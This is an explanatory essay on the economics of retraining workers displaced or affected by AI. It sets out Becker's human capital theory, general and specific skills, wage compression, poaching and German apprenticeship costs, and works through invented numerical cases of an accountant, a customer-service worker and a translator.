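# Who Bears the Cost of Retraining When AI Makes Skills Obsolete Quickly

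## What retraining costs, and the difference between paying and bearing

Retraining means learning new work skills after a career has begun, either to keep up with a changing job or to move into a different one. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds to the need for retraining because software can now do part of what accountants, translators and customer-service staff know how to do, and employers pay less for knowledge they can get from a program. The money and time for whatever the worker learns next must then come from the worker, the employer, the state, or a fund that many employers pay into. *How tech firms should address job concerns and skill development* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, treats "who pays" as the fundamental question of workforce policy and notes that individuals sometimes bear nearly the whole burden.

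The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would have produced, according to research that Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in November in *1m+ missing jobs*. The researchers attribute the gap to people whom employers never hired, not to layoffs, and say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain some of it alongside AI. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) uses a McKinsey model to estimate that about 11 million US workers may need to change occupation over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Far more people would stay in their occupations but still have to learn, since over 70 percent of workers may spend more than 15 percent of their time on new tasks. Other models give quite different totals, but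 the division between the two groups matters whatever the totals turn out to be. Unlike someone who keeps a job, a displaced worker, meaning one who has lost a job because the employer no longer needs a person to do the work, has no wage coming in and no employer with some reason to share the cost of retraining.

### The parts of the cost

The standard way of counting the cost of training comes from the economist Becker (1962), whose *Investment in Human Capital* treats training as an investment that uses resources now to raise what a worker can produce later. Becker counts the trainee's time and effort as well as the teaching, equipment and materials, because all of them could have gone into current output. Training therefore has a cost even when the teacher works for free.

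Tuition is the most visible cost of retraining, but adults may also have to pay for supplies, transport and child care (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005, *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*). The earnings they give up while studying can easily exceed all of these. The paper gives the example of a displaced worker whose yearly pay has dropped from $30,000 to $25,000. If retraining earns the 7 percent a year that researchers find for ordinary schooling, winning back the lost $5,000 a year takes an investment of a little over $70,000. That might cover twenty months of study, with about $30,000 in direct costs and $40,000 in earnings the student gives up. The $40,000 is roughly twenty months of pay at the reduced wage, because the old job is gone and the student gives up only the job available now.

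For a worker who stays employed, the same cost is lost output, since the employer pays the same wage for less work. Much of this cost never appears in a training budget because so much training is informal. In their research review *Firm Training*, Black, Skipper and Smith (2023) count everything from months of classroom instruction to one worker answering another's question. They think the money and time spent on firm training may create value on the same scale as formal schooling. But firms rarely share their records, so nearly everything economists know about firm training comes from surveys, which define training in different ways.

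Displaced workers also lose income between jobs. In the first months, US unemployment insurance replaces only about 47 percent of former earnings on average, according to Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's later reform proposal, *Policies to Reduce High-Tenured Displaced Workers’ Earnings Losses Through Retraining* (2011). But lower pay afterwards usually causes the larger loss. A typical worker with at least three years in the job who is displaced during a recession loses about $220,000 over the rest of their career. By the economists' rule of thumb, 15 percent of that (about $33,000) comes from time out of work and 85 percent (about $187,000) from lower pay afterwards.

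Those figures may not apply directly to AI, because much of the underlying evidence concerns people who lost jobs in Pennsylvania and Washington State between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, many of them in manufacturing. In surveys that the 2005 article reviews, white-collar workers lost about half as much as blue-collar workers. Losses were also much larger for people with longer service. In Washington, workers with under three years in the job were earning about 10 percent less four years after losing it, and workers with six years or more were earning about 30 percent less. Not all of the lost earnings reflect lost skill. Many firms fill their better jobs by promoting from within, so an experienced newcomer may have to start again near the bottom.

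Workers also lose the value of their old skills. When US steelmakers moved from open-hearth to basic oxygen furnaces, many displaced steelworkers could not find another job at a similar wage because employers no longer needed what they knew. If a worker earns $12,000 a year more by using a skill than the next-best job would pay, and that premium disappears ten years before retirement, the worker loses $120,000 before discounting future earnings. This loss doesn't appear in any training budget because it involves no spending.

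Adding that $120,000 to the lower pay in the new job would count largely the same loss twice, once as a lump sum and once year by year. The loss happens whether or not the worker retrains, so it should not affect the decision to take a course. But it does affect who ends up poorer because of AI, and it may be the largest item in that calculation. Its size depends on how fast the skill loses value, which economists often express as a half-life, the time it takes for the skill's market value to fall by half.

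### Paying and bearing

The party that *pays* for training, by handing over the money, may not be the one that *bears* the cost, by ending up poorer. When they differ, it is usually because the cost is passed on through wages.

Suppose a worker produces $5,000 of output a month and earns $5,000. The employer pays $1,500 to send the worker on a course, and the worker produces $500 less that month, so the training costs $2,000 in all. If the worker still earns $5,000 that month, and later pay keeps up with what other firms offer, the employer bears the whole cost. If pay for that month falls to $3,000, the worker bears the whole cost, even though the employer paid for the course. If it falls to $4,200, the worker bears $800 and the employer $1,200.

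Becker's algebra for the general case comes down to one line:

$$W = M - (1 - s)\,C$$

Here $W$ is the worker's pay during training, $M$ is what the worker could have produced without the training, $C$ is the full cost of training, including lost output, and $s$ is the share of that cost the employer bears. With $s = 0.6$, the worker's pay in the example is $5,000 − 0.4 × $2,000 = $4,200.

Few employers would cut someone's pay by 40 percent for a month, but they can shift the cost to the worker less visibly, through a starting salary slightly below the market rate or by withholding a raise. Paying $200 a month less than other firms for ten months shifts the same $2,000. An invoice shows who paid for the retraining, but identifying who bore the cost requires knowing what the worker would have earned otherwise, which nobody can look up.

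The shift can go the other way as well. A worker who pays $2,000 for a course and then collects a $2,000 signing bonus for the new skill has paid and borne nothing. Public money moves only part of the burden. When the state covers tuition, taxpayers bear the tuition and the trainee still bears the income given up while studying. Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, argues that workers always carry some of the cost in time or lost wages, and that for a family without savings even government payment may not be enough to make leaving a job worthwhile. (Jacobs also doubts that the public programs work well, and the evidence on that is mixed.)

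### General and specific skills

How the cost of retraining is divided depends a good deal on how useful the new skill is to other employers. A *general* or *portable* skill is worth as much to other employers as to the present one. Becker's examples are a machinist trained in the army, whom steel and aircraft firms would hire, and a doctor who interned at one hospital and can practice at any other. A *specific* skill raises output only at the present employer. Common examples are knowing whom to ask in a particular company and how its procedures work. A worker who changes jobs keeps the benefit of a general skill, but whoever invested in a specific skill loses that money when the worker leaves.

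Hardly any skills that people learn at work are purely general or purely specific to one firm. Becker recognized this and suggested treating a mixed skill as the sum of a general part and a specific part. In *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, Lazear (2003) offered an explanation of why mixed skills are so common. On his account, each individual skill is general because some other firm uses it, but firms differ in the mix they want. The version published in 2009 gives the example of a firm that needs people trained in computer programming, economics and accounting. Many employers want any one of these skills, but perhaps only one wants all three.

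Suppose an accountant at a tax software company learns to program, and this adds $400 a month to the accountant's output there. At an ordinary accounting practice, which has less use for programming, the same course would add only $80. If that practice is the only other employer in town, the skill is one-fifth general and four-fifths specific. In a large city, where a rival software company would value the course at $380 a month, the same skill is almost entirely general.

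So a skill's portability depends on the labor market as well as on the skill itself. Becker noted that when an employer faces no competition for its workers, practically all training is specific. Lazear concluded that the split of training costs depends on how many suitable employers the market has, and that firms will sometimes pay for training that looks general. Economists have long disputed whether and why firms do this. The same reasoning suggests that skill with an AI product that thousands of firms use will be close to general, while skill with an AI system that one company has set up around its own files will be much less so.

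### Three cases

Three invented workers with round costs show how differently these pieces can combine.

| | A: accountant | B: customer-service worker | C: displaced translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One tool | The role, inside the same firm | The occupation |
| Teaching, materials, travel | $2,500 | $4,000 | $15,000 |
| Working time or income given up | $1,500 | $8,000 | $45,000 |
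| Total | $4,000 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Who would value the new skill | Most employers of accountants | Mainly the present employer | Any employer in the new occupation |

In case A, an accountant takes a short course in an AI tool that drafts monthly accounts. The fee is $2,500, and the course takes 30 working hours worth $50 each. The accountant keeps the same job and title, and most of the old knowledge stays useful. Because any accounting department can buy the tool, the skill is nearly general, and the accountant could take it to a competitor the following month.

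Case B is a customer-service worker at an insurance company whose AI system now answers the routine calls. The company moves the worker to investigating disputed claims. For two months it pays the worker $4,000 a month and gets no useful work, and it spends another $4,000 on instruction. Most of the training covers this insurer's own policies, files and procedures, so it is largely specific to the company, though a rival insurer would pay something for the other skills. The company pays the full $12,000, but the worker may still bear some of this cost if the new role starts at less than claims investigators earn elsewhere.

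The translator in case C earned $48,000 a year until the agency gave the work to an AI system. The best job now open without further training pays $36,000. Moving to a different occupation takes fifteen months, partly because of credentials, which roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require, according to Ramírez and colleagues. Fees, materials and travel come to $15,000, and forgoing the lower-paid job's $3,000 a month for fifteen months adds $45,000. The $60,000 total is in line with the twenty-month, $70,000 program that Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan sketched in 2005, and is if anything low, since prices have risen. Because no employer has a stake in this worker any more, the translator both pays and bears the whole cost unless the state or a shared fund helps.

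The $60,000 leaves out the lost value of the translator's old skill, which is the $12,000 a year between the old wage and the best job now available. Retraining is an attempt to recover that income. If the new occupation pays $48,000, retraining pays for itself in five years, ignoring interest. If it pays $42,000, that takes ten years, and the translator permanently earns $6,000 a year less than before. Both estimates hold only if the new skill keeps its value that long, which depends on the occupation the translator picks. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported on research in which displaced workers earned more after job training, but those who had aimed for occupations highly exposed to AI earned less than those who had aimed for safer ones.

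## Whether workers or firms pay for portable skills

The accountant's course in case A teaches a portable skill. In 1912 the British economist Pigou argued that firms provide too little training of this kind, because a trained worker can quit and use the skill elsewhere. Becker agreed that firms will not pay for portable skills, but thought this did no harm because workers have good reason to pay for them. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, reject the view, shared by Pigou and Becker, that firms will not pay. They describe firms that voluntarily pay for portable skills and explain why a profit-seeking employer might do so.

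### Becker's argument

Suppose the accountant's $4,000 course adds $200 a month to what the accountant can produce. The skill is general, so it adds the same amount at rival firms. If the present employer pays for the course and then gives a $120 raise, a rival can offer $150 above the old salary and still gain $50 a month. Another rival can offer $180, and the bidding stops only when the raise reaches $200. The employer then earns no more from the accountant than from an untrained colleague and has spent $4,000, so an employer that foresees this won't pay for the course.

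The accountant, on the other hand, earns $200 a month more and recovers the $4,000 in 20 months. Because the accountant pays the whole cost and collects the whole return, he or she has reason to take every course that is worth its cost and no others. So Becker concluded that workers pay for general training and buy the right amount of it.

The argument also assumes that the accountant can raise the money, either by borrowing or by accepting lower pay for a while. (In Becker's pay formula, this means that the employer's share $s$ is zero.) And it assumes that an employer that cuts pay in return for training actually provides the training.

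In some jobs, workers do pay for portable skills. Apprentices in earlier centuries often paid their masters a fee or worked for very little until they knew the trade. Acemoglu and Pischke give the example of US securities brokers, many with business degrees, who work for close to the minimum wage until they have their professional certificate. If every job were like this, governments would have little to do, though workers who couldn't raise the money would need loans. A subsidy for everyone could do harm, because workers who could already pay would train past the point where it was worth the cost.

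For specific skills, such as most of what the customer-service worker in case B learns, Becker's answer was instead that the worker and the firm share both the cost of training and the return. If the worker paid for the training, the insurer could later refuse the promised raise, knowing that no other company would pay for knowledge of its procedures. If the insurer paid for everything and kept the whole return, the worker would lose nothing by leaving. Sharing gives both of them a financial reason to continue the job.

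### How well the premises hold

Most employer-provided training seems to be general. In a 1993 US survey reported by Black and colleagues, 63 percent of workers whose employers had paid for formal training said that all or almost all of what they learned would be useful in the same kind of work for a different employer, and another 25 percent said at least half would be. In an earlier survey of employers, 58 percent said that almost all the skills their new hires learned would be useful to other employers. The phrase "same kind of work" probably raised the first figure. But a skill used in only one industry can still be general if many firms in that industry need it, as with running a printing press.

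The premise that competition pushes pay up to output looks much weaker. In two US surveys, employers who called their training valuable to other firms reported that it raised workers' output about ten times as much as their pay. The employers rated output on a subjective scale, not in dollars, so the exact multiple means little. But other researchers found that off-site vocational courses raised pay much less with the current employer than with later ones, which suggests that the current employer kept part of the gain.

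Whether workers can pay for their own training is harder to settle. Lenders can't easily tell who will work hard enough to repay, so few people can borrow against a future salary. Accepting lower pay in return for training is an option mainly for people with savings, since most households want to spend about the same amount each month. Yet Black and colleagues find little sign that lack of money keeps employed people from training. In the OECD survey of adult skills they use, which covers 33 countries, low-paid workers take courses leading to a formal qualification about as often as well-paid workers, even though employers often contribute nothing.

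That result may not carry over to someone like the translator in case C, who has lost a job and needs a new occupation. Cavounidis and Lang (2019), in *Ben-Porath meets Lazear*, show how a borrowing limit can change what people do without showing up in the usual tests. In their example, a painter in Montana needs no license and earns about $36,000 a year. Someone who wants to be a plumber there can take a two-year degree for about $23,000, work three years as an apprentice, and then earn about $52,000 a year. They estimate that the extra training returns more than 11 percent a year, even under assumptions that favor painting.

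Completing half a plumbing course doesn't qualify anyone as a plumber, though. Someone who can borrow only part of the cost may give up on plumbing, borrow a little to become a better painter, and leave the rest of the credit unused. An economist looking for people who have reached their borrowing limit would not count this worker. Cavounidis and Lang acknowledge other reasons to prefer painting. But changing occupations often requires completing all of the training, and the translator's $60,000 is much more than $23,000.

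The premise that firms can be held to their training promises often fails too. An employer controls its workers' time, so it can offer low pay in exchange for training and then put the trainee on ordinary work. A court can check whether someone attended a course, but not how much advice a senior colleague gave. A firm that cheats may get a bad reputation, but outsiders rarely see how much training it provides and can't easily infer it from a former trainee's salary. In Germany, outside bodies certify the firms that train apprentices, and works councils, which represent employees, monitor the training and settle complaints. Acemoglu and Pischke see this as a way to make firms' promises believable.

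### Why a worker's lack of money does not make the firm pay

Workers' inability to pay for general training doesn't by itself explain why firms pay for it, though several economists have offered that explanation. Even if the accountant has no money, a rival will still offer the full $200 a month after the course, and the employer still can't get its $4,000 back. In the formal model in Acemoglu and Pischke's *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (1999), a competitive market in which workers cannot contribute to the cost produces no training at all.

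When firms do pay for general skills, the premise about competition must be wrong. Employers can recover what they spent on training only if they then pay workers less than the value of their output, though that gap alone is not enough.

### When training pays for the firm

Let $t$ be the amount of training, $f(t)$ the worker's output afterwards, $w(t)$ the worker's pay afterwards, and $c(t)$ the cost of the training. All three rise with $t$. Write $f'(t)$ for the output that a little more training adds, and $w'(t)$ and $c'(t)$ for what it adds to pay and to cost. The firm earns $f(t) - w(t)$ from the worker once the training is over, so it keeps training until

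$$f'(t) - w'(t) = c'(t)$$

A worker who pays looks only at the raise, and stops when

$$w'(t) = c'(t)$$

The efficient amount counts everything the training adds, whoever receives it:

$$f'(t) = c'(t)$$

Becker's result is the special case in which a worker's pay equals the value of their output. The firm then gains nothing from training and pays for none of it, and the worker chooses the efficient amount.

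Suppose that each week of training adds $1,000 to the worker's output over the rest of the job, and that $t$ weeks cost $100t^2$ dollars, so one week costs $100 and two weeks cost $400. The efficient amount is five weeks, which cost $2,500 and add $5,000. How much training takes place and who pays for it depend on how much of each $1,000 goes to the worker as pay.

| Of each $1,000, the worker gets | Weeks the firm would pay for | Weeks the worker would pay for | Result |
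|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | 5 | Worker pays for 5 weeks |
| $700 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Worker pays for 3.5 weeks |
| $400 | 3 | 2 | Firm pays for 3 weeks |
| $0 | 5 | 0 | Firm pays for 5 weeks |

In this version, the worker and the firm decide separately, and one of them ends up paying for all the training. When each week of training is worth $400 to the worker, the firm provides three weeks and the worker contributes nothing. A fourth week would cost $700 and bring the worker only $400, so the worker doesn't pay for it, even with ample savings. The worker gets a raise worth $1,200 at no cost, and the firm spends $900 and gets back $1,800.

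Economists call training *firm-sponsored* when the employer bears its cost without recovering it through lower pay during the training. Wages are *compressed* when pay rises by less than output as skill rises. Acemoglu and Pischke's main result is that firms sponsor general training only if wages are compressed. A fixed gap between pay and output is not enough. Suppose a worker always earns $3,000 less than output, perhaps because moving to another employer would cost $3,000. The firm makes $3,000 from the worker with or without training, so it has no reason to pay for training. The worker gets the full $1,000 gain from each week of training and pays for all five weeks.

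Wage compression makes the firm willing to pay for training, but usually for too little of it. In the two middle rows, neither the worker nor the firm gets the whole return, so neither pays for five weeks. A loan would not help, because the worker in the third row isn't short of money. The two sides would do better if they could agree on pay and training before the job starts. They would then choose five weeks and share the cost, but only if the worker could trust the firm to provide the training. Even then, they would choose too little training if the worker might leave, because part of the return would go to later employers who paid nothing toward it (the poaching loss).

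### What compresses wages

Looking for another job takes time and may mean a spell without pay. Replacing a worker is expensive too, so both sides would rather stay together, and they bargain over how to divide what the job produces. If the worker's share is 60 percent, the employer gets 40 percent of any extra output, including what training adds. A skilled worker also loses more by leaving, because the next employer will keep a share of the higher output as well, and unemployment benefits usually replace a smaller part of a high wage than of a low one. Online applications have made job searches much easier since this theory appeared. Black and colleagues report that in US surveys from 2013 to 2017, 21 percent of people with jobs had looked for another in the previous four weeks. Easier searching probably weakens employers' hold on workers, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

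*Hidden ability* also lets employers keep trained workers for less than the training adds to their output. An employer learns during training which workers are good, but other firms don't know. Suppose an employer trains 100 people and half turn out to be unsuited to the work. Training adds $600 a month to the output of a suited worker and nothing to that of an unsuited one. The employer lets the 50 unsuited trainees go, and 10 of the good ones leave for other reasons. Other firms now see 60 trained people looking for work, of whom only 10 are good, so they will pay only $100 a month extra for the training, the average gain across the group. The employer can keep its 40 good workers by matching the $100, and it earns an extra $500 a month from each. If the training had added $600 to everybody's output, other firms would have offered the full $600 and the employer would have gained nothing.

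Acemoglu and Pischke used the German military draft to test whether apprentices who leave their training firm earn less because other employers suspect the firm didn't want them. If so, apprentices who left because they were drafted should earn more than other leavers, since employers know why they left. They did, and they also earned more than the apprentices who stayed. But the comparison rested on only 209 draftees and 631 other leavers, and Black and colleagues note that the estimates are imprecise.

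Firms may also pay for portable training when rivals can't tell what a worker has learned. Rivals won't pay extra for skills they can't see, so the current employer can keep the worker for less and has more reason to fund the training. This can't explain German apprenticeships, whose content is well known, but it may explain a lot of informal training elsewhere. A certificate that every employer recognizes makes it safer for workers to pay for training, because they can prove their skills to other employers, but it makes their own employer less willing to pay.

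General skills are often worth more in combination with specific ones. *Beyond Becker* gives the example of software that is more useful to an employee who knows exactly what the department is trying to do. If the insurance worker in case B learns a general method of data analysis, it might add $300 a month at the present company, whose claims files the worker knows, and $180 at a rival. The rival would offer at most $180 for it, which leaves up to $120 for the insurer. That $120 comes from combining the method with knowledge of the files. If the method added $300 at both companies, the worker would still lose by leaving, because of that knowledge, but the course would not change the size of the loss.

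Cavounidis and Lang add a reason based on bargaining. When changing jobs is costly, the present employer can pay a little less than the best outside offer. A worker can raise that offer by learning skills useful elsewhere, even with no intention of leaving. This effort is wasted from the firm's point of view, so the firm may pay for a lot of training in the skills it does use, to make learning the others less attractive. It can have reason to do this even when many similar firms compete for the worker.

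Wage floors compress wages directly. If a worker produces $2,100 a month and would lose $300 by moving, the firm could pay $1,800 without a minimum wage. With a minimum of $2,000, it earns $100 a month from the worker. If training raises output to $2,250, the firm would still prefer to pay less than $2,000, so the wage stays at the minimum and the firm keeps the whole $150 gain. Employers who can't watch their workers closely may create their own floor, because they have to pay enough to make the job worth keeping. Unions can have a similar effect by raising the pay of the least skilled.

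Becker's theory predicts that a minimum wage reduces training, because it stops workers from accepting lower pay to cover the cost. Some studies find this effect and others don't. Neumark and Wascher estimated that California's high minimum cut training among workers in their early twenties by 3.2 percentage points. Acemoglu and Pischke object that only some of those workers earned near the minimum. Only 2.7 percent of similarly paid workers in other states got any training, so the estimate implies a cut several times larger than was possible. Their own study followed individual workers from 1987 to 1992, as state and federal minimums rose, and found no reduction in training. The evidence on unions is also mixed, with some US surveys showing less training for union members and others showing more.

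### What firms spend on general skills

German apprenticeships are the best-known case of firms paying for portable skills. Firms offer them voluntarily but have to follow a set curriculum, and apprentices take an outside exam at the end. A trainer at a large bank told Acemoglu and Pischke that apprentices rarely found time to learn about the bank's own products.

In 1991 Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Training surveyed firms about the cost of training apprentices. It added up the apprentices' pay, the trainers' pay, materials, equipment and outside courses, and got nearly 30,000 marks per apprentice per year. It then asked supervisors what work the apprentices did and how well, and valued that work at what a skilled worker would have earned for it. This came to about 12,000 marks, leaving a net cost of about 18,000.

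That figure depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that trainers' time counts as a cost. Most trainers also do ordinary work, so one can argue that the firm would employ them anyway and that their training time should be left out. The second is that skilled workers' wages measure the value of apprentices' work. If skilled workers produce more than they earn, as the theory of wage compression requires, their wages understate that value. Acemoglu and Pischke show the effect of doubling the value, but they chose the factor of two arbitrarily.

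| Net cost per apprentice per year, in German marks | All firms | Under 10 employees | 500 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trainer time counted | 17,862 | 15,252 | 25,381 |
| Part-time trainers left out | 6,340 | 1,646 | 17,886 |
| All trainer time counted, apprentices' work valued at double | 6,151 | 3,031 | 15,070 |
| Part-time trainers left out, apprentices' work valued at double | −5,371 | −10,575 | 7,575 |

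Leaving out the part-time trainers is reasonable only if they would otherwise have had nothing to do. Their time has a cost, so the third row is probably a better guide than the fourth. Large firms bear a substantial cost in every row. Small firms may well break even, which would mean that their apprentices pay for the training with their work, as Becker would expect. Black and colleagues go further, saying that apprentices typically bear most or all of the cost of their general training through low starting pay. That is hard to reconcile with the figures for large firms, though Black and colleagues add that such surveys measure accounting costs, which may differ from real costs.

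US temporary-help firms supply workers to other companies for short periods, many of them for clerical jobs. Most of the large firms teach computer and typing skills to anyone on their books who wants to learn, even though trainees are free to leave afterwards. The skills are almost completely general, since they have to be useful to many client companies. Acemoglu and Pischke call this a clear example of firm-sponsored training because the firms bear all the monetary costs. But the firms don't pay people for the hours they spend learning, so the two sides share the cost under Becker's definition, which includes the trainee's time. Autor (1998) explains the training with a model in which able people choose firms that offer it and accept lower pay at first because they expect to do well later. More competition among such firms can then lead to more training.

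### Whether trainees accept lower pay

If workers bear the cost of general training, they should earn less while they are learning. John Barron and co-authors looked for this in a 1982 survey of US employers about the last person each had hired. New hires got an average of 151 hours of mostly informal training in their first three months, nearly 30 percent of their working time. Those who got more training did not start on noticeably lower pay. Training was linked to faster growth in both output and pay, but the link with output was five times as strong.

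Becker could still be right despite this finding, because the same employers probably chose more able people for jobs with a lot of training. They saw more applicants for those jobs and spent longer on each one. An able worker may accept a lower wage than other firms would pay and still earn as much as a less able colleague who gets no training. A researcher who can't see ability will conclude that the trained worker gave up no pay.

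Later studies tried to deal with this, and some support Becker. When Barron and colleagues returned to the question in 1999 and allowed for how complex the job was and how hard the firm had searched for a worker, they found modestly lower starting pay in jobs with more training. Puzzlingly, they also found that people who got less training than others in the same job tended to earn more, but people who got more training did not tend to earn less.

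Parent, also in 1999, followed more than 5,600 young Americans and found that those in the middle of training earned clearly less than those who weren't, after adjusting for how much training each person got over the whole job. Black and colleagues treat this as modest evidence that workers bear some of the cost. Parent also found that training completed with an earlier employer raised pay by as much as training with the current one, as expected if employers compete for skills and can see them. By contrast, in a British study by Booth and Bryan, each course raised pay by 2.4 percent at the firm that paid for it and by 7.8 percent at the next one. But the study covered only three years, so everyone counted as trained by a previous employer had recently changed jobs, and Black and colleagues are reluctant to read much into the difference.

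Overall, these studies provide little evidence that workers pay for general training through lower starting wages, and a good deal of evidence that employers spend money on it. Most of the studies are more than twenty years old, and all rely on people remembering their training correctly.

### Comparing countries

The theory of wage compression seemed to explain why Germany and Japan trained more than the United States, since pay differences were smaller in those two countries and workers changed jobs less. In figures from the early 1990s, 71.5 percent of young German workers and 67.1 percent of new hires in Japan had received formal training, against 10.2 percent of Americans in their first seven years of work. Acemoglu and Pischke warned that the countries had collected these numbers in different ways.

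The OECD survey, which used nearly the same questions in every country, shows a different pattern. US firms provided more formal and informal training than German or Japanese ones. Black and colleagues compared countries by the share of workers in formal training that their employers helped pay for. This share tended to be higher where people left their jobs more often (a correlation of 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) and lower where protection against dismissal was stricter (−0.29). Both results are the reverse of what one would expect if firms train because workers stay. Only income inequality had the relationship Acemoglu and Pischke would expect, with somewhat less training in more unequal countries (−0.22).

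These are simple correlations across a few dozen countries, and the survey covers people aged 25 to 59, which leaves out most German apprentices. They don't support Becker's theory either, because employers helped pay for the training. But they make it hard to argue that a country gets more firm-sponsored training just by making it harder for workers to leave.

### What the employer would pay for the accountant's course

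Whether the accountant or the employer pays for the course depends on how much of the extra $200 a month goes into higher pay. If the raise is $100, the employer keeps $100 and recovers the $4,000 in 40 months, provided that the accountant stays and the tool stays in use. Many employers would think that too long. But the tool is common, and if the course ends with a certificate that other firms trust, they might push the raise up to $180. The accountant could then pay for the course and recover the money in about 22 months, while the employer, keeping only $20 a month, would need nearly 17 years.

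## Poaching and how much training it prevents

If the accountant in case A gets a raise of $100, the employer recovers the $4,000 only if the accountant stays for 40 months. Economists call it *poaching* when another employer hires a worker whom the first employer trained and wanted to keep. An accountant who quits to follow a spouse to another city has not been poached, because no other employer lured them away. Hiring the translator in case C is not poaching either, because the agency no longer wanted the work and laid the translator off.

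An ordinary resignation can cost an employer as much as poaching, because in both cases the $100 a month stops and the next employer gets the skill. So the training a firm provides depends on how many of its good workers it expects to lose for any reason, whereas the studies of poaching count only those who left for a better offer.

### Where the loss comes from

In Becker's competitive market, trained workers can take their skills elsewhere, as Pigou feared, but no employer loses anything because the workers paid for the training themselves. Rivals have to pay them the training's full value ($200 a month in the accountant's case). Acemoglu and Pischke remark that poaching in such a market is in a sense always complete, since every worker already earns the most that any rival would offer.

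The loss returns when pay rises by less than output. If the next employer also raises the accountant's pay by only $100, it makes $100 a month from a course that cost it nothing. Malcomson, Maw and McCormick (2000), in *General Training by Firms, Apprentice Contracts, and Public Policy*, explain that this gain arises because other employers can't see a worker's ability, so the next employer can pay a good worker who moves for personal reasons less than that worker produces. Stockinger and Zwick (2017), in *Apprentice Poaching in Regional Labor Markets*, add that a poacher may also learn for free which trainees turned out well, and may weaken a competitor by hiring them.

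To put this into the training firm's rule, let $q$ be the probability that the worker leaves as soon as the training ends. The firm pays $c(t)$ whatever happens, but earns $f(t) - w(t)$ only if the worker stays, so its expected profit is

$$(1-q)\,(f(t) - w(t)) - c(t)$$

It adds training until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

$$(1-q)\,(f'(t) - w'(t)) = c'(t)$$

With $q = 0$, this is the rule for a firm whose workers never leave. The efficient amount of training has not changed, provided that the skill is worth as much at the next employer, because leaving moves the extra output to another firm without destroying it. If the next employer also pays $w(t)$, the value of a little more training divides into three parts:

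$$f'(t) = \underbrace{(1-q)(f'(t)-w'(t))}_{\text{training firm}} + \underbrace{w'(t)}_{\text{worker}} + \underbrace{q\,(f'(t)-w'(t))}_{\text{later employers}}$$

The training firm counts only its own part. The part that goes to later employers is the *poaching loss*.

In the earlier example, each week of training added $1,000 to output, $t$ weeks cost $100t^2$ dollars, and the efficient amount was five weeks. Suppose the worker gets $400 of each $1,000 as pay.

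| Chance that the worker leaves | Training firm expects | Worker gets | Later employers expect | Weeks the firm would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $600 | $400 | $0 | 3 |
| 20% | $480 | $400 | $120 | 2.4 |
| 50% | $300 | $400 | $300 | 1.5 |

When one worker in five leaves, the firm provides 2.6 fewer weeks of training than the efficient amount. Two of those weeks are lost because of the worker's raise, and would be lost even if nobody left. Only 0.6 of a week is due to departures. When half the workers leave, the firm would pay for only a week and a half of training. Workers who have the money would pay for two weeks themselves, so their training doesn't fall below that. Poaching therefore reduces training most for workers who can't pay for it themselves.

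If the firm and the worker agreed on pay and training in advance, they would count the worker's $400 as well as the firm's $480 and choose 4.4 weeks of training, which is still 0.6 of a week short.

A firm can reduce the later employer's gain, though. Malcomson and colleagues consider an employer that promises, before training starts, to pay a high wage to every apprentice it keeps. It will then keep only the good ones, so other firms can tell that anyone it kept is good. If such a worker leaves later, the next employer has to pay more and gains less. Trainees also accept lower pay at the start because they expect higher pay afterwards.

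### How a market can settle on little training or a lot

So far $q$ has been a fixed number, but a worker's reasons for leaving depend partly on how many others leave. Acemoglu and Pischke show this with a small model. A quarter of new workers turn out to be unsuited to the job and produce nothing. Each of the others produces $1,000 without training and $2,200 with it, and training costs $300. (The dollar signs are added for illustration.) Every worker also learns how much better another job would suit them, a benefit worth between $0 and $1,000. Outside employers can't tell who quit and who was laid off, so they pay all job changers the same basic wage, plus the value of the better fit.

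With these numbers, the market can settle in either of two ways.

| | Firms don't train | Firms train |
|---|---|---|
| Training firm's wage offer | $860 | $1,250 |
| Basic wage at other firms | $720 | $310 |
| Good workers who quit | 86% | about 5% |
| Average pay of those who change jobs | $1,270 | $880 |

When most good workers quit, a job seeker is probably good, so other firms pay well, which leads more good workers to quit. When hardly any good workers quit, most job seekers are people whom a firm has let go, so other firms pay them little and good workers stay.

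A single firm can't easily move from one pattern to the other. If it trains its workers while everyone expects trained people to change jobs freely, the basic outside wage for a trained worker in the model is about $1,420, and about 61 percent of the good trainees leave. The firm then earns roughly $110 per trainee, which doesn't cover the $300 cost of training. When everyone expects trained workers to stay, the firm earns about $670 per trainee from the same training.

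In the market with more training, fewer people end up in the job that suits them best, and those who change jobs earn less. Total income is higher with training when training costs $300, but lower when it costs $600.

Acemoglu and Pischke thought the model might describe Germany and the United States. A typical American man held six jobs in his first ten years of work, while a typical German man held one or two. The later OECD survey found that US firms provided more training than German ones, which makes it doubtful that the model fits the two countries, although the survey mostly leaves out apprentices.

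### How often firms poach German apprentices

Poaching is hard to measure because records of job changes don't show whether the old employer wanted the worker to stay. Mohrenweiser, Backes-Gellner and Zwick (2011), in *Poaching and Firm Sponsored Training*, found a way around this using German social security records. German apprentices are especially easy to poach because other firms already know what they have learned, their contracts end the day after the final exam, and the law doesn't let the training firm reclaim its costs from those who leave.

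The economists compared people who had finished the same apprenticeship at the same firm in the same year. They counted a departure as poaching if it met two conditions. First, the person who left was earning more at the end of training than every colleague who stayed, which they took as a sign that the firm rated this apprentice highest. Second, the person's first skilled wage at the new firm was higher than that of the best-paid colleague who stayed, which suggests that the old firm could not or would not match the offer.

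About 10 percent of apprentices changed employers within ten days of finishing. Of these, 9.6 percent met both conditions, and 2.9 percent of training firms lost at least one apprentice this way. The share of firms rises to 4.1 percent if the only condition is that the leaver had earned more than the average colleague who stayed. Poaching was less common in blue-collar manufacturing trades (6.4 percent of those who moved) than in white-collar occupations (11.9 percent), even though the blue-collar apprentices cost firms about three times as much to train.

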